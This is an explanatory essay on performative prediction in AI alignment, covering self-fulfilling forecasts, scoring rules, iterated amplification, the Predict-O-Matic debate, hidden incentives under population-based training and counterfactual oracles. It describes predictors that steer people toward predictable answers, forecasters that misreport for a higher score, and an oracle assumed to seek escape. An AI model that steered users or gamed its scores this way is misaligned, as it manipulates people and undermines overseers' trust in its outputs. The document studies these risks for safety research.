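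In 1954, economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, asked whether a public forecast could come true even though publishing it affects the outcome. In their argument, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell, the actual chance of an event is a function of the announced chance, and both lie between 0 and 1. If the graph of this function has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announced chance equals the actual chance. This is the same kind of fixed point as in J = R[J].

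So an honest public forecast exists. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a forecaster who wants the highest score would report it. In their model, *p* is the reported probability distribution and *q* = *f*(*p*) is what the forecaster believes after reporting *p*. The function *f* describes how the world responds to the report. The forecaster knows *f*, but the person who sets the scoring rule does not. In this model, a report is honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that *p* = *f*(*p*). A report is *performatively optimal* if it has the highest expected score given its own effect on the outcome.

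Suppose a screen shows Hugh the probability that he will say yes to the connection, and every 10 points added to that figure make him 2.5 points more likely to say yes. Suppose also that 75% is the fixed point, so if the screen shows 75%, he does say yes 75% of the time. Then

*f*(*p*) = 0.75 + 0.25 × (*p* − 0.75).

The honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.1875. If the predictor shows 87.5% instead, Hugh's chance of saying yes rises to 78.1%, and the expected squared error falls to its minimum, 0.1797. This performatively optimal forecast is more than nine points too high, and a predictor with an accurate model of *f* could calculate that. The exaggeration adds some error, but making Hugh more predictable removes more. If Hugh were twice as suggestible, with the same fixed point, the best forecast would be 100%, although he would then say yes only 87.5% of the time.

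These figures depend on the quadratic score, but the problem arises under every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the world could respond in a way that makes this the only fixed point while a different forecast scores higher. They start from a world in which every forecast comes true once someone has made it. Some more extreme forecast then scores higher than the chosen point, because *G* is convex. Next, they shift the world's response slightly towards the chosen point, which becomes the only forecast that comes exactly true. Scores change only slightly, so the more extreme forecast still scores higher. The forecaster can therefore gain from a forecast that won't come exactly true, even though the outcome in this world always moves less than the forecast does.

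For two outcomes, a little calculus shows how common this is. Let *g* be the slope of *G*, and let *f*′ and *g*′ be the slopes of *f* and *g*. At a performatively optimal forecast other than 0 or 1, the expected score must be level, which gives

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *g*(*p*) / *g*′(*p*).

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, *f*′ is how strongly the forecast moves the outcome, *g* is how much the honest score gains when the outcome shifts slightly, and *g*′ is how heavily the rule penalizes a small misreport. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point (*f*′ = 0) or the fixed point happens to be where the honest score is lowest (*g* = 0). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if *f* is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability of either happening is zero. The theorem holds for any number of outcomes, as long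 as the optimal report gives each one a nonzero probability.

The 2022 post compares the forecaster to a trader on a betting market. The trader buys contracts that pay $1 if a certain candidate wins, until the price matches the trader's own probability that the candidate will win. A trader who holds many of these contracts wants the candidate to win. If paying slightly too much for one more contract makes a win more likely, the gain on the other contracts can exceed the loss on that one. Maximising a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market, so a forecaster who can affect the outcome has the same reason to report a probability higher than it believes.

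### Several forecasts that would come true

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate once announced. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consult the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under the response function they chose, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would match the resulting probability of a run. Forecasts of 10% and 90% tie with an expected log score of −0.325, while 60% scores much lower at −0.673, so the score doesn't favor the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive.

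The forecaster can score even higher with a forecast that is not a fixed point. With this response function, the highest expected score comes from announcing a 97% chance of a run, which makes the actual chance about 94%. The forecast is off by only about three percentage points, so an audit of its accuracy would reveal little error. But if the forecaster had announced 10%, the actual chance would also have been 10%, and the bank would probably have survived.

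In general, a forecaster choosing only among honest forecasts will prefer one that is not a weighted average of the others. With two outcomes, this means the highest or lowest available probability. Predictability is a poor guide to which of these is better for people. The 2022 post gives an extreme reason for concern, which is that the most predictable worlds are more likely to be ones where humans are dead or controlled by a misaligned AI. The problem with the bank exists even if that claim is wrong.

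### How large the errors can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how far a performatively optimal forecast can be from the truth:

‖*p* − *f*(*p*)‖ ≤ *L_f* *L_G* / *γ*.

The left side is the straight-line distance between the reported distribution and the actual one. For scale, moving seven points of probability from one outcome to another is a distance of about 0.1. The three quantities on the right are:

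- *L_f*, the most that the actual distribution can move per unit of movement in the forecast. It is 0 if forecasts have no influence.
- *L_G*, the steepest slope of *G*, or the most that an honest forecaster's score can gain per unit of movement in the actual distribution.
- *γ*, the least curvature of *G*. The more sharply *G* curves, the more a misreport costs.

For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, this means the stated probability can be wrong by at most half of *L_f*. For the log score, the slope of *G* has no upper limit, so the researchers use a version of the bound that compares slope and curvature at each forecast separately. The maximum error is then about 0.22 times *L_f*, less than half the maximum under the quadratic score. If Hugh moves 2.5 points for every 10-point change on the screen, the worst possible errors are 12.5 points under the quadratic score and between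 5 and 6 points under the log score.

The researchers then simulated forecasters to see how close their errors would come to this limit. With two outcomes and a linear response to the forecast, the worst errors reached the limit exactly whenever the slope was at most 0.5. Errors shrank at higher slopes, but only because the outcome then follows the forecast almost one for one, so nearly any forecast turns out to be close to right.

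They also generated 1,000 random response functions over five outcomes and found the optimal forecast for 948 of them, giving up on each of the other 52 after two minutes. The distance between forecast and truth averaged 0.100, with the middle half of cases between 0.042 and 0.138. This error correlated only modestly with the strength of the forecast's influence (about 0.31) and slightly more with the fixed point's distance from an even split among the five outcomes (0.41).

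These simulations show that large errors can occur without a specially constructed example. We can't infer from them how large the errors would be with a real person, because the response functions were not fitted to human behaviour. The simulations also assume that the forecaster has an exact model of its own influence and always finds the best possible forecast.

### Whether another scoring rule would help

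The error depends on the ratio of *g* to *g*′, and whoever designs the scoring rule controls both. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Their rule's slope grows exponentially, *g*(*p*) = e^(*Kp*), so *g*/*g*′ is 1/*K* everywhere. A larger *K* brings the forecast closer to the truth.

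However, this rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. To keep the error below one point when Hugh moves 2.5 points for every 10, *K* has to be 25. The rule then penalizes a small misreport near 90% almost 500 million times as heavily as the same misreport near 10%. A model trained with this rule might learn almost nothing about forecasts where the penalties are small. Every rule with such a guarantee provably has a similar defect, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

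With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts, not even an impractical one. The possible forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and *G* is like a landscape above it, with contour lines connecting points of equal height. Along some stretch of contour, the uphill direction hardly changes, so misreporting there barely lowers the expected score. The world might respond to such a misreport by moving the actual distribution uphill. For every proper rule, some response function makes misreporting raise the expected score in this way. The unavoidable error is at least proportional to *L_f* when *L_f* is small. The constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so the theorem rules out perfect honesty but doesn't show that the error must be serious.

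The result for yes-or-no questions offers little help in training a predictor of Hugh's essays, because a written answer has far more than two possible outcomes. These rules also address only the gap between a forecast and the truth, so they would not prevent the vague report on the incoming flight, where the predictor forecasts Hugh's answer honestly and gains by changing what he reads.

### The Predict-O-Matic

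*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that the alignment researcher Abram Demski published in October 2019, described many of these difficulties informally before the theorems appeared. The forum LessWrong lists it as an example on its page *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, which defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely to come true when someone makes it.

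In the story, a company has built a machine that can predict almost anything and learns from its errors. An intern points out that the machine's predictions affect what happens, and that several predictions might each come true once made, so the machine will have to settle on one somehow. A mathematician objects that the learning algorithm only pushes outputs towards what people have already observed, and does not plan ahead for reward. The machine might never settle on a self-fulfilling prediction, and could keep cycling through predictions instead.

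An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit from knowing something others don't and so have a reason to cause events that only they could have foreseen. An engineer then suggests that the machine might even maximise prediction error. Demski does not endorse any one character's view, and he meant the ending to show that none of them had understood the machine.

The economist's argument implies that a predictor could steer people towards being more predictable or less, depending on how training scores it. If training scores a model on its own loss, the model does better when Hugh gives a stock reply. If training scores it on how far it beats a rival, it gains nothing from a stock reply, because the rival can predict that too. It would do better by prompting an unusual answer that the rival couldn't predict.

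### What happens to the standard

If Hugh misses his connection, he will find out that an hour was too short. The choice of a transit system has no such check, and the considered judgment of the people answering is the only standard for a good answer. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* lists a person's ability to handle all the factors people care about as an advantage of human oversight. But Hugh can weigh the long walk between the gates only if he reads about it. After the vague report, he still gives the answer himself, but he doesn't know about one of the reasons he would have for saying no.

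The loss does not reveal this, because it measures how well the predictor's output matches Hugh's answer, and the match has improved. Checking that the forecasts are honest would not help either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can match the distribution of outcomes exactly and still explain none of the variation in them. For example, if a predictor gave every traveller a 95% chance of answering yes, and 95% of them did, the forecasts still would not help anyone identify the 5% who said no. In the limiting case, a predictor could always return Christiano's virus-like answer, which all readers write down as their own, and its loss would be zero.

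The damage can also spread in iterated amplification. Hugh's stock reply about the connection becomes a training label, so the model learns to give it directly. When another copy of Hugh is planning a whole journey and asks whether an hour is enough, the model answers that it is plenty. The copy has no reason to doubt this answer, because it is exactly what Hugh said.

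## Does ordinary supervised training reward steering?

The vague report would lower the predictor's loss by 0.495 nats, but training won't necessarily lead the predictor to write vague reports. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the computed loss. If the computation treats Hugh's answer as given, the gradient leaves out any reduction in loss that comes from making him easier to predict.

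### One model in two roles

It helps to write the loss as if two separate models were at work. One, with parameters θ, predicts Hugh's final answer. The other, with parameters φ, writes the subanswers that he reads beforehand. For a question Q,

L(θ, φ) = average of −log P_θ(A | Q),

where A is what Hugh writes after reading subanswers from φ. Changing θ changes the forecast of A, and changing φ changes A itself.

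In iterated amplification, one model plays both roles, so the loss in use is L(θ, θ). Its derivative has two parts:

d/dθ L(θ, θ) = ∂L/∂θ + ∂L/∂φ, with both parts evaluated at φ = θ.

The first part shows how to predict the answers Hugh is already giving. The second shows how to change the subanswers so his answers fit the forecast better. Perdomo and colleagues define the same kind of two-role loss for predictive models in general and call it the *decoupled performative risk*.

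Supervised amplification follows only the first part. In the 2018 procedure, X trains only on the question and the final answer, so no gradient can reach the subanswers through Hugh's answer. The subanswers also come from an average of X's recent versions, whose parameters, φ, differ from the θ that training adjusts.

### The update that training leaves out

Nobody can differentiate Hugh, and his subanswers are sampled words, which don't vary smoothly. The second part of the derivative still has a definite value, because the model gives each possible subanswer *s* a probability π_φ(*s*), and this probability does vary smoothly with φ. Let ℓ(*s*) be the average loss on the main question after Hugh has read *s*. Then

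∂L/∂φ = average over *s* of ℓ(*s*) × ∇ log π_φ(*s*).

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make *s* more likely. A step that lowers the loss therefore makes a subanswer more likely if the loss that follows it is below average, and less likely if that loss is above average. This is the update rule of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with −ℓ(*s*) as the reward. Supervised training leaves out this update, which would reward the model for subanswers after which Hugh's answer is easy to predict.

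In the connecting-flight example, Hugh says yes half the time after a full report and 95% of the time after a vague one. Suppose the model sometimes gives him a full report and sometimes a vague one, and forecasts his answer from the question alone, as in iterated amplification. Its best forecast is then his overall rate of yes answers.

| Share of vague reports | Best forecast of yes | Loss after a full report | Loss after a vague report |
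|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 0.710 | 0.546 |
| 40% | 68% | 0.763 | 0.423 |
| 80% | 86% | 1.058 | 0.242 |

If the share is 20%, supervised training on the main question moves the forecast to 59% and stops there. The omitted update would also raise the share of vague reports, which would widen the gap between the last two columns.

Supervised training can change the reports in two ways. Training each report toward its own target makes vague reports rarer, unless Hugh might have written either a vague report or a fuller one. And because the same parameters produce forecasts and reports, a training step that improves the forecast can also make the reports vaguer or fuller as a side effect. The reports' effect on Hugh plays no part in choosing that step.

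### Where supervised training comes to rest

Programmers call the omission of such a term a *stop-gradient*. Machine learning libraries provide an operation for this, which returns a number unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing derivatives. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson) analyzes how this affects a forecaster whose forecasts influence the outcome.

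For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the forecast and *f*(*p*) the resulting chance of yes. As before, *G* is the expected score of an honest forecast, *g* is its slope, and *g*′ is the slope of *g*. The derivative of the expected score, counting the forecast's influence, is

*g*′(*p*) × (*f*(*p*) − *p*) + *f*′(*p*) × *g*(*p*).

Setting this sum to zero gives the earlier formula for the error in a performatively optimal forecast. The stop-gradient removes the second term. Since *g*′ is positive for the usual strictly proper rules, the remaining term is zero only when *p* = *f*(*p*), so training can settle only on a forecast that comes true.

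The screen that shows Hugh a probability illustrates the difference. Raising the displayed probability by 10 points raises his chance of saying yes by 2.5 points, and the fixed point, where the two are equal, is 75%. If the screen starts at 50%, he says yes 68.75% of the time. A predictor retrained on those answers shows 68.75%, and he then says yes 73.4% of the time. The next round gives 74.6%, and later rounds approach 75%. If the forecast started at the performatively optimal 87.5%, retraining would also bring it down to 75%.

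Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from deploying the stable one. In the two-role notation, θ* is stable if L(θ, θ*) is lowest at θ = θ*. Christiano's condition J = R[J] applies the same idea to a person's answers, so a supervised predictor that converges and matches its labels perfectly is at one of his fixed points.

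Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss curves upwards in the model's parameters by at least a fixed amount γ.
- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of change in the data.
- The data change by at most ε per unit of change in the parameters, and ε is less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The first condition does not hold for large neural networks, so the theorem does not cover language models.

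Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a case where retraining never settles. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is 90%, these patients get extra care, 20% die, and training lowers the forecast. Once it falls to 70% or below, the extra care stops, 90% die, and training raises it again. No forecast comes true, because the death rate is 20% for any forecast over 70% and 90% for any other. A predictor that maximised its score would announce exactly 70%, the closest forecast to the 90% death rate that doesn't trigger extra care.

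Prediction markets, which Christiano proposed as another way to approximate HCH, can also end up near a fixed point. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, each trader's influence on the price depends on their share of the capital. A trader with a tiny share can't move the outcome much, so accuracy accounts for nearly all of that trader's score. The price is close to a fixed point if all the traders are small, but a large trader can gain by distorting it.

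### A bank run that nobody chose

A predictor at a fixed point is accurate, but the people it makes predictions about may still be badly off. The newspaper forecast of a bank run from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how this can come about. If *p* is the announced chance of a run, the actual chance is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Suppose the newspaper retrains its model after every round, so that the next forecast equals the frequency of runs under the last one. Two newspapers with this policy start 20 points apart:

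| Round | First newspaper | Second newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |
| Limit | 10% | 90% |

A forecast of 60%, the tipping point, would also come true, but the slope of *f* there is 1.225, so any small error grows from round to round. At 10% and 90%, the slopes are 0.4 and 0.64, so errors shrink toward zero.

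The second newspaper ends up helping to cause the runs it predicts. Each correction was reasonable, because the previous forecast had been slightly too low. Retraining would not take the forecast to the score-maximising 97%, because at 97% runs would be slightly rarer than forecast, and training would pull it back down. But the bank's customers still face a likely run, only because of where the forecast started. Nobody had a reason to prefer 90% to 10%.

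Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model brings about never give a reason to change it. A predictor of Hugh could end up in one once its reports have led him to stop asking about crews, because a model trained on his later estimates learns that crews don't matter to him. His judgment would have got worse even though the predictor did not steer him and was not rewarded for its influence.

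A very small asymmetry can also determine which prediction a predictor settles on. In a comment on a forum post about Demski's Predict-O-Matic, Vanessa Kosoy describes a predictor that names one of two events, A or B, at random according to its estimated probabilities. When it names A, A happens 99% of the time. When it names B, B always happens. The predictor treats its announcements as having no effect and estimates how often each event occurs. If it names B with frequency *x*, then B happens with frequency *x* + 0.01(1 − *x*), which is slightly higher than *x*. Its estimate for B therefore rises until it names only B.

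### Can a predictor without a self-model make self-fulfilling predictions?

Kosoy was replying to *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019), which argued that Demski's machine would not make self-fulfilling predictions by default. In John_Maxwell's view, today's learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but the machine would not identify that object as itself. John_Maxwell calls such a predictor a *dualist*.

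His example is a stock analyst who thinks a company's shares are overvalued and will stay that way for a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column will make investors sell, which would make its forecast wrong. The analyst then looks for a forecast that will still be true once people have read it. John_Maxwell points out that ordinary forecasting doesn't need this extra search. A predictor also can't use its answer as an input while it is still working that answer out.

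Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. If the data force a model to represent its own behaviour, it will contain the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its world model. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, and would thereby identify itself with the model represented there. John_Maxwell answered that the prediction machinery is program code, which training doesn't tend to shorten. Hubinger replied that in a model like GPT-2, training produces almost everything that makes the predictions. They did not reach agreement. Hubinger seems right about where the machinery is, but sharing it would not by itself show that a model uses its self-knowledge to choose among predictions.

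Demski's reply matters more for iterated amplification, because it doesn't depend on self-knowledge. Suppose someone often asks the predictor what they will do, and tends to do it if they can see how. The first predictions make the person's behaviour a little more regular. The predictor learns the new pattern, especially the parts that work well as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski concludes that the person and the predictor together perform an optimisation that neither performs alone. If the predictor learns to anticipate this process, it may predict the end state directly, so that some of the search for a fixed point happens inside the model.

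Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about training. When the training data is a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, a model gains nothing from understanding its own influence. When the model makes predictions about the real world and developers compute the loss from what happens next, being able to find self-fulfilling predictions is an advantage. Finnveden was confident that an algorithm that tried random changes until something worked would end up with a model that could do this. He was less definite about gradient descent, which holds the data constant when it computes each step.

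The winning entry for the prize, by a commenter called Bunthut, showed that a crude belief about the machine could be enough to cause steering. Suppose the predictor believes that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecies lead to the most paperclips. Someone asks the predictor how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. People who trust digital records less use more paper, and so need more paperclips. The predictor therefore infers that the box will give the lowest probability that would come true once announced. Since the announcement would make that probability correct, the predictor gives it as its answer. The predictor doesn't have the goal of making paperclips, and it need not know that it is the box.

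In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell accepted that dualism is not enough to prevent self-fulfilling predictions. Operators might keep asking the same question until the answer stops changing, with each forecast accounting for how people will respond to the previous one. Two predictors without self-knowledge could also arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction if each learned what the other had predicted.

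A predictor may well need a representation of its own influence before it can steer, because steering means choosing an answer for its effect. But it can come to make self-fulfilling predictions without such a representation.

### Recent evidence of drift

Several recent studies examine how language models can shift the data on which later models train, either directly or through their users.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models entrench people's beliefs by learning them and repeating them back. The researchers examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after releases of new GPT versions and stayed lower. They regard this as the first real-world evidence of such a loop. The finding is suggestive, but a new release can change who uses a system and what they use it for. People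 can also send less varied messages without having become less thoughtful.

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) reports another experiment, this one without people in the loop, in which researchers repeatedly trained language models on data that included model-written text. The quality and diversity of the models' output fell more when the human-written data had a varied vocabulary, and less when it was of high quality and covered a wide range of meanings. Political slant could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the slant of the human text. The result fits the bank example in one respect, since the same training loop led to different outcomes from different starting points.

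Drift can also mislead developers about how well a model works. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's effect on the people in its sample from its effect on the wider population. In the worst case, the people in the sample make the model's predictions come true while the population does the opposite. The paper proves limits on how badly a model can generalise in these conditions, and finds that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from the world. In iterated amplification, the sample would be the people who supply the labels. If they had adapted to the model over months of work, its low loss on their answers would not show that it could predict anyone else's.

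Removing machine-written text from the training data would not be enough either. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that filtering can keep a dataset clean but can't make people's behaviour independent of the models they have used. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. The problem is serious for anyone who wants labels from unassisted people, because last year's reports may still influence Hugh's thinking even when nobody shows him a new one.

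In all of these cases, models could shift their own data even if training had not rewarded them for it. To test whether training rewards this, researchers need an environment in which a model can do better by changing its future data, and a comparison between training methods.

### How the reward can return

Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to optimise over its influence even if nobody computes a gradient through that influence:

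- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as competition between firms.
- A model that learned only from historical data goes on to work in a setting where its predictions affect the outcome, and generalises badly.
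- Developers produce powerful models by a method that isn't based on gradients.

The first and third depend on what the trained model itself aims at, which the form of the gradient does not determine. The second and fourth concern the training process, and researchers can test them in small experiments.

Developers can also put the missing term back directly. Treutlein and Hudson note that their result depends on differentiating the score of each observed outcome. If developers instead use a *policy gradient*, a reinforcement learning method that estimates how the average score changes with the model's choices, the training signal again includes the forecast's influence on the outcome. For Hugh's predictor, this would happen if developers rewarded a whole transcript, including its subanswers, for how well the model predicted his final answer. The book-summarising team avoided this reward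 by scoring each summary separately.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that selection among models can bring back the reward for steering. They coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift", which the book-summarising team later used for its models' changes to their own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

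One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. The researchers set the agent's learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. Cooperating is the failure in this test because the agent gives up reward now to put itself in a better position later. A predictor that wrote a worse subanswer to make later questions easier would be doing the same.

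Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters. They ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. With large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's learning rule still ignored the future. A steady defector gets −0.5 in every round and a steady cooperator gets 0, so population-based training keeps the cooperator when it compares their latest rewards.

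A second test used supervised learning. The model predicts two random quantities that average zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes its expected squared error in the current round. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. A prediction just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other quantity's variance from the error later. Models given ordinary training again did not learn to make this trade, but models given population-based training often did.

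Cooperation can also arise without selection. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, led the agent to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs without any outer procedure. An agent that is cooperating now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so its records make cooperation look better than it is. For these runs, the researchers had planted a false memory of defecting and fixed the first state. Without these changes, the agent always learned to defect.

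Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them and use it more if they like what they see. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change occurred only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests less than ordinary training did.

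The researchers tried to hide the incentive again by *context swapping*, in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment, so each takes over the situation another left. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost to the level of ordinary training, except that groups of 10 with replacement after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation, where the copies diverged and came to need different recommendations.

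A thought experiment isolates the effect of selection. After each episode, an algorithm keeps the model unchanged if it succeeded and randomises all its parameters if it failed. Although the algorithm uses only the result of the current episode, a model that fails 10% of the time has less than one chance in 30,000 of surviving 100 episodes, while one that arranges easy episodes for itself and fails 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance. After a long enough run, the surviving model will probably be one whose behaviour helps it succeed in later episodes. Gradient descent lacks this mechanism because each step moves away from parameters that raise the current loss, even if they would reduce later losses.

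In practice, developers combine gradient descent with selection by training several versions of a model with different settings and keeping the one that performs best. This selection is far weaker than population-based training with 1,000 agents, since picking one of ten versions conveys only about 3.3 bits of information. That is too little to build an elaborate strategy, but enough to favour a tendency that already differs between versions, such as vagueness. Whether selection favours vagueness in Hugh's predictor depends on the test, since the vague version scores better on the main question in live use but worse on old transcripts.

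## Can training remove the reward for steering?

Supervised training updates don't reward steering, but selecting among models or switching to reinforcement learning can bring the reward back. It would be safer if making people predictable never improved a model's score under any training method. Researchers have proposed two ways to do this. *Counterfactual oversight* hides the model's output from the person whose answer serves as the label. *Joint scoring* lets people see the output but makes predictors compete, so a more predictable outcome helps all of them equally and gives none an advantage.

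### Training only on answers nobody saw

Christiano's essay on Arbital about a human in a "counterfactual loop" concerns autonomous systems that make many decisions, such as which assets to buy. Each system should do what a human overseer would tell it to do, but the overseer has no time to look at every decision. A companion essay, Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, adds that the choice of training cases should come after the model has made its decision. Together, they give this procedure:

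1. The model predicts what the overseer would say about a decision, and the system acts on the prediction.
2. A random draw comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
3. On heads, the overseer studies the context and gives a real judgment, possibly much later. The model trains on it.
4. On tails, nobody consults the overseer, and the case produces no label.

The overseer reviews so few decisions that they can spend hours on one the system made in seconds. Christiano suggests that one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

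Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed nearly the same design to address a different worry. An *oracle* is an AI that can act only by answering questions. They assume that it wants to escape and that at least one possible answer would get its users to release it. In their *counterfactual oracle*, a random event called an *erasure* occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

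Let F be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer, and E the erasure. Let I_E be 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, *o*),

where S is a proper scoring rule. Only erased episodes count, so the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure, E(F | E). And since nobody reads *o* in those episodes, E(F | E, *o*) = E(F | E), which means the answer cannot move its own target.

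Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network trained only on erased episodes, where nobody saw the forecast, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts remained wrong. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with the forecast unpublished earned 7.8 after the network published a forecast of 6. A forecaster looking for a number that would come true could have announced 10.5, and the company would have earned 10.5.

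Wei Dai explained in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the two ideas in its title are the same. In machine learning terms, an erasure means that the current episode will train the model. Wei Dai lists four features of this setup: supervised training, labels that the model cannot influence, training that continues during use, and random choice of the training episodes.

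The independent labels remove the reward for steering within the episode. If Hugh answers without seeing anything the model wrote, his answer doesn't depend on φ, the parameters that write the subanswers, so ∂L/∂φ is zero in the two-role loss L(θ, φ). Ordinary supervised training ignores this term even when it isn't zero. Here it is zero, so reinforcement learning or selection could not find such a reward either.

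Influence can still carry over from one episode to the next. If Hugh reads the model's reports on 99 days out of 100, he may stop asking about crews, and his unaided answer on the remaining day will reflect that. Developers might also give each candidate model its own users and keep the candidate with the lowest loss on erased episodes. That could favour a model that had simplified its users' habits. Armstrong and O'Rourke claim safety only for tasks that remain episodic, meaning that the oracle's reward does not depend on later questions.

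Christiano's version needs an extra precaution because the system acts on the model's prediction even when the draw comes up heads. The overseer would have to judge from a record of the original context, without seeing what the system did or what happened as a result.

### The price of a random sample

Developers usually collect training data first and deploy the model afterwards. By then the world may have changed, and the data may contain coincidences that don't hold elsewhere. With random selection, any question in live use can become a training question. If the model cannot predict which questions will be selected, the training questions are a fair sample of the rest, and a model that does well on enough of them should do well in general. Christiano considers this overkill in most cases and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random draw. He wants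 to know whether a robust and practical solution exists, even if people end up using a less demanding one.

How practical it is depends on the number of labels. Suppose Hugh's predictor answers a million questions a year, and a careful human answer takes two hours.

| Share of questions a human answers | Labels per year | Hours of human work | Failure rate that a clean record rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
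| 0.001% | 10 | 20 | above 26% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | above 0.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 20,000 | above 0.03% |

The last column uses 95% confidence. Ten labels provide little assurance, since a model that failed on one question in five would still have an 11% chance of passing all ten. They also teach the model little. The 2018 amplification procedure used a program in place of the human, and it needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to that program on its simple tasks. A share near 1%, or about ten people working full time, is therefore more realistic for a model that has to learn mainly from these labels.

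Christiano gives two reasons why the overseer must sometimes be consulted. An overseer who is never consulted may forget what the job involves, and the model needs examples. A more capable model could get by with fewer examples because it could learn from other evidence. For example, if someone says "Please be careful with those boxes", it could infer that they will probably object to any plan that involves dropping the boxes.

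*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) introduces a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users never lose an answer. But without real erasures, developers have no unaided human answers to check the imagined ones against.

### What developers could hide in amplification

Christiano's two essays and Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper don't discuss a person who needs the model's help to answer, so the reasoning in this subsection is an unpublished inference from their designs.

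Developers could hide both the model's forecast of Hugh's final answer and its subanswers from him. Iterated amplification already hides the forecast. Hiding the subanswers would get rid of the vague report on Hugh's incoming flight, but Hugh would then answer alone. Training would produce a predictor of unaided Hugh, and his answers would no longer improve as the model did. Amplification can have the other three features on Wei Dai's list, but its labels cannot be independent of all models, because Hugh is supposed to benefit from a model's help.

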